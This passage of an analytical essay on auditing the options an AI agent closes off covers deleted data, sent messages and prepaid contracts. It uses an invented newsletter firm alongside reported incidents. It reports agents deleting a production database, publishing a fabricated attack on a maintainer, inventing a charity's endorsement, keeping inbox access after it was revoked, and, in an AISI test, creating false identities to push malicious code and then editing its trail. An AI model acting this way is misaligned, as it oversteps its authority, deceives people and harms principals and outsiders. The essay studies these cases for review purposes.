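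Crane published his account the next day. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

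Reports based on that post describe the loss as permanent. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs treats the three months of data as gone for good. The AI-written summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss".

Both companies later announced that the data was back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, for ABC News, that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that it took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the customer has "all their data". He explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made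 the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

Railway has an interest in saying that nothing was lost. Crane had much less reason to say so, since he had publicly attacked the company and contacted a lawyer the day before. His confirmation is therefore strong evidence that at least most of the data was recovered. It is less clear whether the restored copy included everything up to the moment of deletion. PC Gamer describes it as "a more recent backup", which could leave a gap, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that the data apparently came back in full.

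The deletion was R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's classification. The prior state existed, but PocketOS couldn't restore it, or even find out that it existed, without Railway. If Crane had relied on Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, he would have concluded that the data was gone. A reviewer should therefore ask the provider's engineers whether the data can be recovered, since they may know of copies that customers can't see.

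Other customers may find recovery harder. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote about it. When another customer, docrocket-mad, accidentally deleted a production database, a reply on Railway's public forum said the company could do nothing without backups that the customer had made or switched on. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer to look at the case.

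Even a complete restoration on Sunday could not help a rental firm that needed its data on Saturday morning. PocketOS's customers had also spent the weekend adding bookings to the three-month-old copy, so replacing that copy with Friday's database would have erased those bookings unless someone merged the two.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested through its API, as it already had for deletions from its dashboard, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. If the same agent made the same call today, the customer would have two days to undo it without Railway's help.

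### A television season without a working backup

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, a few weeks before its premiere. The production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server, according to the newspaper's sources as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had also failed, but the raw footage survived.

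The agent's part in this is disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" and the failed backup. TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The loss was the same whoever deleted the edit, but an audit of the agent would first have to establish what part it played.

The producers can cut the season again from the footage. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone and that several hundred people will have to help redo it. The premiere has moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027. The new edit won't be identical to the old one, so recutting compensates for the loss rather than undoing it, though viewers may never notice the difference.

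At PocketOS, the deletion appeared to have removed everything, but a copy turned up within two days. In Sweden, the most valuable raw material was never lost, but replacing the edit will take months. Neither loss is irreversible as a whole, but nobody can now hand over those cars on that Saturday or broadcast the season on 22 November.

How completely an option has been closed depends on how much money and time it would take to reopen it. The reviewer has to compare both with what the principal could accept. A two-day wait might mean little to a firm that uses its database for annual accounts, but it was a crisis for firms with customers waiting at the counter.

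Other deletions by agents varied in how much could be recovered. Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but the professor recovered them through Dropbox (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Claude also deleted the home directory of a developer who had no daily backup, and he pieced most of his data together from Git, session logs and other traces (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*).

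TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case with a worse outcome, taken from a since-deleted Reddit post. An agent removed about 48,000 live files along with Git's stored copies. Git could still list thousands of the file names, but the contents were gone. The list at least tells the owner what to look for elsewhere. In all three cases, what the owner could recover depended on which copies happened to exist outside the agent's reach.

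### The newsletter archive before and after day 30

The engagement history in the invented case moved from one class to another without the agent doing anything further. Counting from the Thursday when the agent closed the account:

| Time | Where the history is | What getting it takes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | In the firm's open account | An export, if the old provider offers one | Nothing to undo yet |
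| Up to day 30 | In the closed account | A request that the old provider has to grant | R3 |
| From day 30 | Nowhere, unless another copy exists | No known method | R4 |

The closure on the Thursday made the history harder to recover. Until then, the firm could perhaps have exported it without help, but afterwards it needed the old provider, as PocketOS needed Railway. The extra effort was small, perhaps an email and a few days' wait. After the purge, the history may be impossible to recover. A finding about reversibility therefore needs a date, because the history was still recoverable on day 29 but probably not on day 31.

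The firm's real deadline was somewhat earlier than the purge. If the old provider takes a week to answer such requests, it might not read a message sent on day 28 until the data has gone. A reviewer who finds the problem while the account still exists should ask for a hold on the purge before doing anything else.

Asking the old provider about backups is still worthwhile after day 30, since deleting data from a live system doesn't always delete every copy. Retention periods give some idea of how likely a copy is to survive. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists 6 days for daily backups, 27 for weekly ones and 89 for monthly ones. If the old provider kept monthly backups for 89 days and the purge didn't delete them, the last copy of the history would have expired by day 119. The firm asked after six months, about two months past that date.

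Restoring a backup can itself close off options. On Railway's platform, restoring one backup removes any newer ones, according to Railway's database guide. Copying the newer ones elsewhere first would preserve them.

If no copy turns up, the firm has to look for substitutes for the lost data. Staff may have saved old reports or charts that contain part of the history. By then, the new provider may also have six months of data on who opens the newsletter. That may be enough to identify readers who have recently lost interest, but not to show how the firm's readers changed over five years.

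## Sent messages, disclosures and damaged reputation

A firm can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't use a backup to reverse a sent message's effects on what other people know and how they behave, because those effects are outside the firm's systems.

When an agent sends an email, the sender's mail server sends a copy to the recipient's server, which stores it. The sender can't normally delete that copy. The "undo" button in some mail programs works only because the program waits a few seconds before sending. The software may take a while to send a mass mailing, so someone who notices early enough can cancel the messages that haven't gone out.

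An author can take down a web post, but anyone who has read it still knows its contents. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class as irreversible any content deliberately delivered to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later. By that rule, an email about a change of address is as irreversible as one that leaks a trade secret, so a reviewer still has to work out whether the principal lost anything they valued.

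### Four closures from one message

A message can disclose a secret, make a commitment, reveal a negotiating position, or reduce people's trust in the sender. Sometimes it does several of these at once.

| Effect of the message | Option the principal loses | What a reviewer can observe | What a correction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret is out | Choosing who learns it, when and in what words | Recipients, bounced messages, opens, replies that mention it | Add context, or make the secret useless; readers still know it |
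| A commitment is made | Refusing, or offering other terms | Acceptances, purchases and plans that rest on it | Withdraw it before anyone relies on it; after that, someone usually has to pay |
| A negotiating position is revealed | Getting better terms than the worst it would accept | The other side's offers before and after | Little, unless the principal's position really changes |
| Trust in the sender falls | Being read and believed next time | Complaints, cancellations, blocked sender addresses | Reassure those who read it; people who have blocked the sender won't receive it |

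Some disclosures are easier to remedy than others. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the firm can make that password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy if the agent reveals a customer's medical condition.

The loss in a negotiation is harder to see, because the deal may still go through. Suppose an agent is renewing an office lease and mentions that its firm would pay up to $5,000 a month. The landlord had been lowering the price and now stops at $5,000. That is some evidence that the disclosure lost the firm a lower rent, though the landlord may have intended to stop there anyway. Telling the landlord that the figure was a mistake will do little, but finding another office at $4,600 would help a lot, because the firm would then have a real reason to refuse $5,000.

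Some of the observations in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. Email services usually record an "open" when the recipient's program loads a tiny image in the message. Some programs load images automatically and others block them, so the count can be too high or too low. A reply is better evidence that somebody read the message. To establish that the recipient relied on it, the reviewer has to find out what the recipient did next.

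### A statement that somebody relied on

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's mistake. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), shows that an automated statement can cost its principal money.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While Moffatt was looking for flights, Air Canada's chatbot wrote that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week of the first purchase, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

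Rivers treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the other party made it carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

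On this reasoning, the chatbot's answer did not become a promise that Air Canada had to keep. The airline owed money because a customer had acted on the answer. In practice the two came close, since Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. That came to 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be $10 short.)

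For an audit, the important date is when the recipient relied on the message. Until Moffatt booked on 11 November, Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot's answer at no cost. After the booking, a correction could only protect other customers. The accurate page elsewhere on the site did not help the airline, because Rivers saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another. A firm that tries to correct an agent's email by updating its website may have the same problem.

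Air Canada also pointed to a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted it, the airline produced no evidence otherwise, and Rivers deducted nothing. When an outsider has suffered the loss, the principal can't decide alone that a substitute is good enough.

The Moffatt decision carries limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but calls it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem "only rather superficially". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. The case also involved a chatbot answering a customer's question on the airline's own site. When an agent writes to strangers on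 its own initiative, there is the further question of whether it had authority to speak for its principal.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

Air Canada was the chatbot's principal and had to pay after the ruling. In several other incidents, most of the loss fell on people who had never asked the agent for anything. An option audit concerns the principal's options, so a reviewer should record these losses separately. They still matter to the people who suffer them, and the principal may end up paying for them.

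Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised in the discussion thread and in a further post.

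The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh can't verify this account. He gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. The activity record fits the explanation he considers most likely, since the post came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

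Shambaugh lost some control over what people find when they look him up. He worries that a future employer's AI tool will find the post attacking him and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. He does not describe this happening, so it is a risk and not yet a known loss. He also spent hours that day writing a reply, which he believes has worked for now. The agent's apology probably did less, because the post stayed online and someone who finds it through a search may never see the apology.

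The operator lost very little. The agent's GitHub account is no longer active, but nobody has publicly connected the operator's name with the post, and the operator could start again with a new account. A firm that sends a newsletter under its own name can't escape damage to its reputation by opening a new account.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the technology site Ars Technica then withdrew a story about the incident. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh regards the episode as an example of trust working properly, since readers knew whom to hold responsible. But the site had also said that it withdrew the story for not meeting its standards, and some readers concluded that the attack itself had never happened. Shambaugh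 asked the site to restore the text and give the specific reason. Other corrections can fail in the same way if they don't identify the statement that was wrong.

### An endorsement that never happened

In the AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, several agents share a group chat and work towards goals that Sage sets. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. A reviewer who counted the send commands in the log would have overestimated the number of recipients several times over.

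One of the goals was to reduce global poverty. The agents built an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and promoted it to charities. Only Heifer International answered, and two of its representatives separately declined. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim became more exaggerated over dozens of emails, until one agent wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

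Heifer lost some control over what it appears to endorse, even though it had clearly refused. To repair this, someone would have to write to everyone who received the claim, and only Sage has the list. Promoting the tool did not require false claims. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model in the project, sent seven emails, all accurate. AI Village has since told its agents not to send unsolicited emails, so it has given up the accurate ones too.

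### False identities at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found more calculated deception when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

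In the most serious incident, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer refused to approve the code.

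That refusal protected the project's users, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If the deception had succeeded, the maintainer would have lost the chance to make an informed decision about the code. Honest newcomers may still wait longer, because maintainers who have dealt with invented contributors have reason to check every newcomer more carefully. Nobody has measured this smaller loss. AISI, as the principal, stopped the related evaluations and cut internal access to its most capable models, steps it can reverse.

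The institute warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. It had set up some of the tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. It also can't yet establish when the agent understood that the people were real, though the maintainer faced the same pressure either way.

AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. Shambaugh, by contrast, asked GitHub to keep the account used to attack him, as a public record. Malicious code has to come down quickly because someone may run it, but a reviewer should save a copy of the pages first, especially if the agent has been editing its own posts.

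Some agents have also written in their own users' names without permission. Instinct, a personal assistant, sent emails without its users' consent during private testing and kept accessing inboxes after they had revoked its access, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026). The users, who were the principals, lost the choice of whether to write, and recipients may have had no way of knowing that the users hadn't decided to send the emails.

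### Tracing lost trust to one message

It is hard to tell from public reactions how much a message damaged an agent's reputation. When MJ Rathbun posted a link to its attack in the matplotlib thread, the comment received 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, according to Longterm Wiki. Most readers who reacted disliked the comment, but the count doesn't show how much they had trusted the agent beforehand or whether they would accept its code in future. Measuring a loss of trust requires observing the same people before and after the message, or comparing the recipients with similar people who didn't receive it.

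People may also direct their anger at someone other than the sender. In December 2025, an AI Village agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike, thanking him for his contributions to computing. The programmer Simon Willison traced the email to the project. In a furious public reply, which appears in Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness*, Pike attacked people who spend trillions on equipment and damage the planet. That description fits the AI industry much better than it fits Sage, the small non-profit behind the project. Sage probably lost some goodwill, but so did companies that had nothing to do with the email.

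Blame is even harder to assign when the sender doesn't exist. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes press enquiries from Michael Chen, a reporter the news site had invented. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, noticed the loaded questions and had a colleague at another organisation run the email through an AI detector. Other people had answered such enquiries, and the news site published their answers. They can't take those answers back, and they may be less willing to talk to a real reporter next time. RNZ (2026) points out that Moffatt could at least follow a paper trail back to Air Canada, whereas a fictional correspondent leaves nobody to hold responsible.

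Everyone knows who sent the newsletter firm's email, but the firm would still struggle to measure the damage. Suppose 40 of its 4,000 customers (1%) leave in an ordinary month, and 60 leave in the month after the email. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. But the firm had also switched the newsletter to a new provider, and more copies may have landed in spam folders as a result. The apology and the switch affected all 4,000 customers at the same time, so the firm can't tell which one drove people away.

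The firm could have compared departures with and without the apology if the agent had left it out for a randomly chosen half of the customers, but the estimate would have been rough. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 customers who received only the announcement left, compared with 30 of the 2,000 who also received the apology. The 95% confidence interval for the number of extra departures would run from about −4 to 24. The firm couldn't rule out that the apology had no effect, even though 50% more customers left in the group that received it.

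When the agent closed the old account, the firm also lost its engagement history, which would have shown how customers behaved before the apology. That history was the best means of measuring the effect of the agent's email.

### The announcement and the apology

The newsletter agent's email contained an announcement and an apology, which need separate findings. If the announcement gave the wrong date for the move, a second email could correct it, because customers had little reason to act on the date.

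The apology for "past data problems" is much harder to correct. Before the agent sent it, the firm could decide whether, when and how to tell customers about any problems. It no longer has that choice with anyone who read the email.

The value of the choice depended on what the problems were. If the firm had suffered a data breach that the law required it to report, it could only have chosen the wording and perhaps the timing. If the problems were trivial, such as misspelt names, the apology probably made them sound worse than they were. If there were no problems, the firm now has to deny something it has just apologised for, and some customers will take the denial for a cover-up. The reviewer should therefore find out early what the agent was referring to, starting with its instructions and reasoning trace.

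A customer who later claims that the firm mishandled their data could produce the email as an admission. In Moffatt's case, an Air Canada representative conceded by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Rivers lists this among the facts but doesn't mention it again when he finds the airline negligent. The newsletter apology is vaguer. It doesn't identify what went wrong, when, or whose data was involved, so the customer would still have to prove all of that. Some places, including British Columbia, have laws that limit the use of an apology as evidence of fault, so the apology's effect also depends on where the customer brings the claim.

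The firm should check its liability insurance before it writes again, since policies often forbid the insured to admit fault without the insurer's consent. It should also consider how many people need a second email. Writing to all 4,000 customers would draw the attention of those who ignored the first one. If only 30 have asked what the apology meant, the firm could reply to just those 30. But if customers need to protect themselves, for example by changing a leaked password, the firm should send all of them a second email with a plain account of what happened.

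## Spent budgets, binding contracts and dependence on a vendor

Money differs from a deleted file or a disclosed secret because any other money can replace it. If an agent spends $1,000 and the principal can find another $1,000 the next day, the principal is poorer but can probably still do everything it had planned. The options it loses are the other things the money could have bought before more became available.

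An agent can therefore close off an option without wasting anything. It may pay a fair price for something useful but leave the principal unable to afford something more urgent.

### What else the money would have bought

The newsletter agent left $400 of its $10,000 budget. On the monthly plan, $7,200 would have remained after the first payment. Suppose that two weeks later a trade fair offers the firm a stand for $3,000. Applications close at the end of the month, and the firm's next budget arrives in three months. If the firm has no other funds, it can't apply in time, and it loses whatever it would have gained from the fair beyond the $3,000.

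If the firm could have borrowed $3,000 for three months at 12% a year, it would have paid $90 in interest and gone to the fair. The loss is then about $90, plus the trouble of arranging the loan. A reviewer should therefore find out how quickly the principal could have raised more money, and at what cost.

An agent can also make funds unavailable without spending them. If it puts down a $5,000 deposit on a venue and gets it back after 60 days, the accounts show no loss, but the firm may have missed a payment due on day 30.

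Money can buy almost anything, so a reviewer can easily make a long list of things the principal could no longer afford. The reviewer needs evidence of a purchase the principal actually gave up, such as an email turning down the stand.

### The choice to wait

The usual rule for an investment is to go ahead if the expected benefits exceed the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, explain the shortcomings of the orthodox theory and introduce an alternative, now usually called real options. On this view, someone who makes an irreversible purchase also uses up the choice to wait and decide later with better information. Pindyck argues that the value of that lost choice belongs in the cost of the investment. (Quasi-option value, a related idea, concerns the information that may arrive during a delay.)

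In a set of teaching slides, Zhao gives the example of an investment that costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, those payments are worth $50 or $150, so investing now yields an expected profit of $16. If the investor waits a year to learn which it will be, they can invest only in the good case and make $66. Half of $66, discounted by a year, is $30, so waiting is worth nearly twice as much as investing now.

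According to Zhao, waiting has value when the payoff is uncertain, the investor can learn something by delaying, delay is possible, and the investment is irreversible or costly to reverse. The newsletter agent's prepayment seems to meet all four conditions. The firm had barely tried the new provider and would have learned a lot from a few months of use. The Friday deadline applied only to the move, so the agent could have paid monthly and still finished on time.

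### Prepaying for 24 months

The agent paid $7,200 for 24 months. On the monthly plan, the firm would have paid $2,400 if it left after six months and $9,600 if it stayed for all 24. Let p be the probability, judged on the Thursday when the agent paid, that the firm would leave at month 6. The expected cost of the monthly plan is then 2,400p + 9,600(1 − p), or 9,600 − 7,200p. The two plans cost the same when

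9,600 − 7,200p = 7,200, so p = 1/3.

Prepaying gave up the option to leave, but it was a good bet if the chance of leaving was below one third. At a 10% chance, the monthly plan would have cost $8,880 on average, which is $1,680 more than prepaying. At 50%, it would have cost $6,000 on average, which is $1,200 less.

The calculation counts only payments to the new provider. It fits a firm that would leave at month 6 on either plan, since whatever it paid a competitor afterwards would be the same. The break-even point depends heavily on when the firm might leave:

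| Month of leaving | Cost of the monthly plan up to then | Chance of leaving at which the two plans cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,200 | 29% |
| 6 | $2,400 | 33% |
| 12 | $4,800 | 50% |
| 15 | $6,000 | 67% |
| 18 | $7,200 | 100% |

If the firm uses the service for 18 months or more, prepaying costs no more than the alternative. When the firm doesn't yet know how long it will stay, prepaying is cheaper on average if its expected use is longer than 18 months. The firm had been with its old provider for at least five years, which suggests that it doesn't switch often, but it had no experience of the new one.

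The comparison so far assumes that the firm could choose a plan only once. If the provider would still have sold the remaining 18 months at $300 each after a six-month trial, the firm could have paid $2,400 for the trial and then $5,400 to stay, for a total of $7,800. That is only $600 more than prepaying at the start, and leaving at month 6 would have saved the firm $4,800 compared with prepaying. Prepaying then beats the trial only if the chance of leaving is below one in nine, or about 11%. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether the discount would still have been available later. If it was a one-off offer, the threshold remains one third.

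The cost of exporting data can change the threshold. Suppose the firm would have to pay a contractor $1,200 to get its data out. If it would move to a competitor under either plan, it would pay the $1,200 in both cases, and the threshold wouldn't change. But if the firm gave up newsletters and only wanted to keep its data until month 24, a prepaid account could keep storing it. A monthly customer would have to export the data at month 6, which would raise the cost of leaving to $3,600 and the threshold to 40%.

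An expensive export also makes the firm less likely to leave. This lowers p, the chance of leaving, and makes the prepayment look wiser, although the firm may be staying only because it can't afford to go. The reviewer should therefore ask why p was low.

### Formats and the cost of moving

Switching costs are everything a customer has to pay or do to change supplier. A contract stops binding the customer on a known date, in this case after 24 months, but dependence on a vendor's own formats has no end date and usually grows as the customer builds more on the service.

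A newsletter firm can normally export its customer list as a plain table. An automated series of emails built in its email provider's editor may be much harder to move. If rebuilding the series would take 40 hours at $50 an hour, and a competing provider charges $50 a month less, the firm would need 40 months to recover the $2,000 after switching.

Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, lists other costs that don't appear on the old provider's bill, such as testing and reconnecting applications, or paying two providers during the change. He suggests a trial export to show which files, permissions and connections need separate attention. A reviewer can run the same trial with the new provider while the firm still has an account there. A trial in the first month would show how dependent the agent's choice had made the firm before the firm built anything more.

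### How the EU Data Act changes the loss

The law can let customers leave a vendor even when their contract appears to prevent it. The EU's Data Act, for example, regulates how customers leave cloud providers, among other things. It came into force on 11 January 2024, and DLA Piper's *Understanding switching rights under the Data Act* (2025) gives 12 September 2025 as the date it began to apply in part.

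Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a provider can require at most two months' notice of a switch. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it justifies why 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. The provider may charge up to the direct cost of the switch until 12 January 2027, and may not charge for switching from that date.

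The ban on charges doesn't cover services that are mostly custom-built for one customer, so an agent that orders one may give up the option to leave without charge, which the standard version would have offered. Providers can also still pass on the cost of transferring data out when a customer uses two services in parallel, though TechRound reports that Google has dropped that charge.

The ban may save a small firm very little. TechRound reports that most Amazon Web Services customers already pay nothing for transfers because the first 100 gigabytes each month are free, and a newsletter archive could easily fit within that. Staff time will probably cost more. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that some services take a lot of time to select, test and set up, and doubts that many customers will want to switch before their contract term ends.

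The Act could let the firm recover much of its prepayment. Jurainfo, a Danish legal site, reports that providers will probably have to refund unused prepaid amounts if customers leave early. They may charge a proportionate penalty, for example by taking back an upfront discount. If the newsletter firm left at month 6, the unused 18 months would be worth $5,400. The provider might be able to keep $600 of this, the discount on the six months the firm had used. The firm would then have paid $2,400 in all, the same as on the monthly plan. On those terms, prepaying would have tied up the firm's cash, but the firm could still have left early.

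If the provider could keep more, the loss would return. Prepaying is cheaper only if the chance of leaving at month 6 is below one half with a net refund of $2,400, or, again, below one third with no refund.

It is unsettled whether the firm could demand any of this. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* that the Act leaves unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or only have their data transferred. It is also unclear whether the switching rules cover many online software services, which might include a newsletter provider. The reviewer should record the prepayment as a possible closure until a lawyer has looked at the contract.

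The rules may also change. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on a package of amendments on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The amendments are not yet law, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Council's position to cause debate.

Greenberg Traurig describes an earlier Council draft that would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. The draft would also exempt smaller providers of services other than basic infrastructure from most switching duties under contracts made by 12 September 2025. The newsletter firm may well have made its contract with its old provider by then.

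Under the current rules, the contract must list every category of data that the customer can export. If those rules covered the old provider, the agent could have checked the contract before closing the account to see whether the engagement history was exportable.

### Agents with money to spend

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid. The shop could still sell the cubes, so the purchase was partly reversible, but it couldn't spend that cash on other stock until it did.

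Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared in the later phase, after an upgrade to newer models and better tools. But the agent still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. The results are therefore weak evidence of how it would have spent the money alone.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent that had to approve financial decisions. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A firm that has one agent approve another's purchases may get less protection than it expects.

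In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded 69 employees' belongings for a week without anyone approving the deals. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One bought its owner a snowboard he already had. The deals averaged about $21, so few of these purchases can have limited the owners' options much. Anthropic says agents shouldn't work this way in the real world.

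In some runs of the experiment, Anthropic randomly gave participants a stronger or a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants still rated the deals as equally fair. A principal who is content with a purchase may not know what else was on offer, so an audit can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing was lost.

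Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit and spend less than $100,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large, unnecessary orders. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, summarising a Bloomberg report, says these included too many kinds of scented candle and that the shop lost about $13,000 early on. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

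The biggest commitment was the three-year lease, which was not the agent's. It costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the full term, and one of the founders says in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) that the company helped with signing it. The shop can sell surplus candles at a discount, but the rent is due whether or not anyone comes in. A reviewer who looked only at Luna's purchases would miss most of the money Andon Labs had committed.

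Simulations allow longer tests. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for 180 days with limited cash. Only a few kept it running to the end, and even the best finished well behind a reference strategy that had information the models lacked. An agent that runs out of cash halfway through loses all the sales it could have made afterward, which can be worth far more than the modest overspend that caused the shortfall.

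Other simulations mainly measure final earnings, which don't show what an agent had to turn down. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents traded as coffee farmers, roasters and retailers for 90 simulated days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, the best open-weight model made ¥416,252 in a simulated year of running an online shop, 38% more than GLM 5.2.

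*E-Commerce Bench* is a simulation in which fixed rules determine what customers buy and what suppliers concede, so a researcher could rerun the year without one large order and see what else the agent would have done with the money. *Business Arena* (2026), another benchmark, describes a tension between realism and ease of evaluation. Real markets contain hidden facts and have no single correct course of events to compare with.

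### What a long contract can buy

Committing to a supplier can save money. A supplier that knows a customer will stay can plan around that income and may offer better terms. The newsletter firm got a discount of $2,400, a quarter of the monthly plan's total price. If the firm was certain to stay for two years, prepaying was equivalent to earning about 37% a year on the money. In that case, even a firm borrowing at 12% should have taken the offer.

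A long contract can also guarantee a price. Suppose the provider raises its monthly price from $400 to $500 after month 6. Staying for the full 24 months would then cost $11,400 on the monthly plan, and the break-even chance of leaving would rise from 33% to about 47%. But the guarantee depends on the provider staying in business. If it closes after ten months, the firm may lose the remaining $4,200.

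When a contract guarantees one party a price, another party takes on the risk that the price will change. In Project Vend, an employee asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions. The manager agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose and the employee paying it if the price fell. If the price had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

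Commitment can even open options. The newsletter firm's provider, for example, might build a custom connection to the firm's sales software only if the firm signed for two years. Similarly, if the landlord had refused to let the shop by the month, Andon Labs could not have run its experiment on that street without a long lease.

A reviewer should therefore weigh what the principal gained from the contract against the loss of the option to leave. For the newsletter firm, the known gains are the discount and a fixed price. The reviewer should also check whether the provider offered a less binding contract, such as a 12-month plan or a right to leave after six months for a fee, and whether the agent asked about one. Even if the prepayment was a good bet, the reviewer should separately consider whether the agent had authority to commit the firm for two years.

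## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

Six months after the move, the newsletter firm can't get its engagement history. To call that a closed option, a reviewer has to choose another course of events in which the firm could still get the history, and compare the outcome with it.

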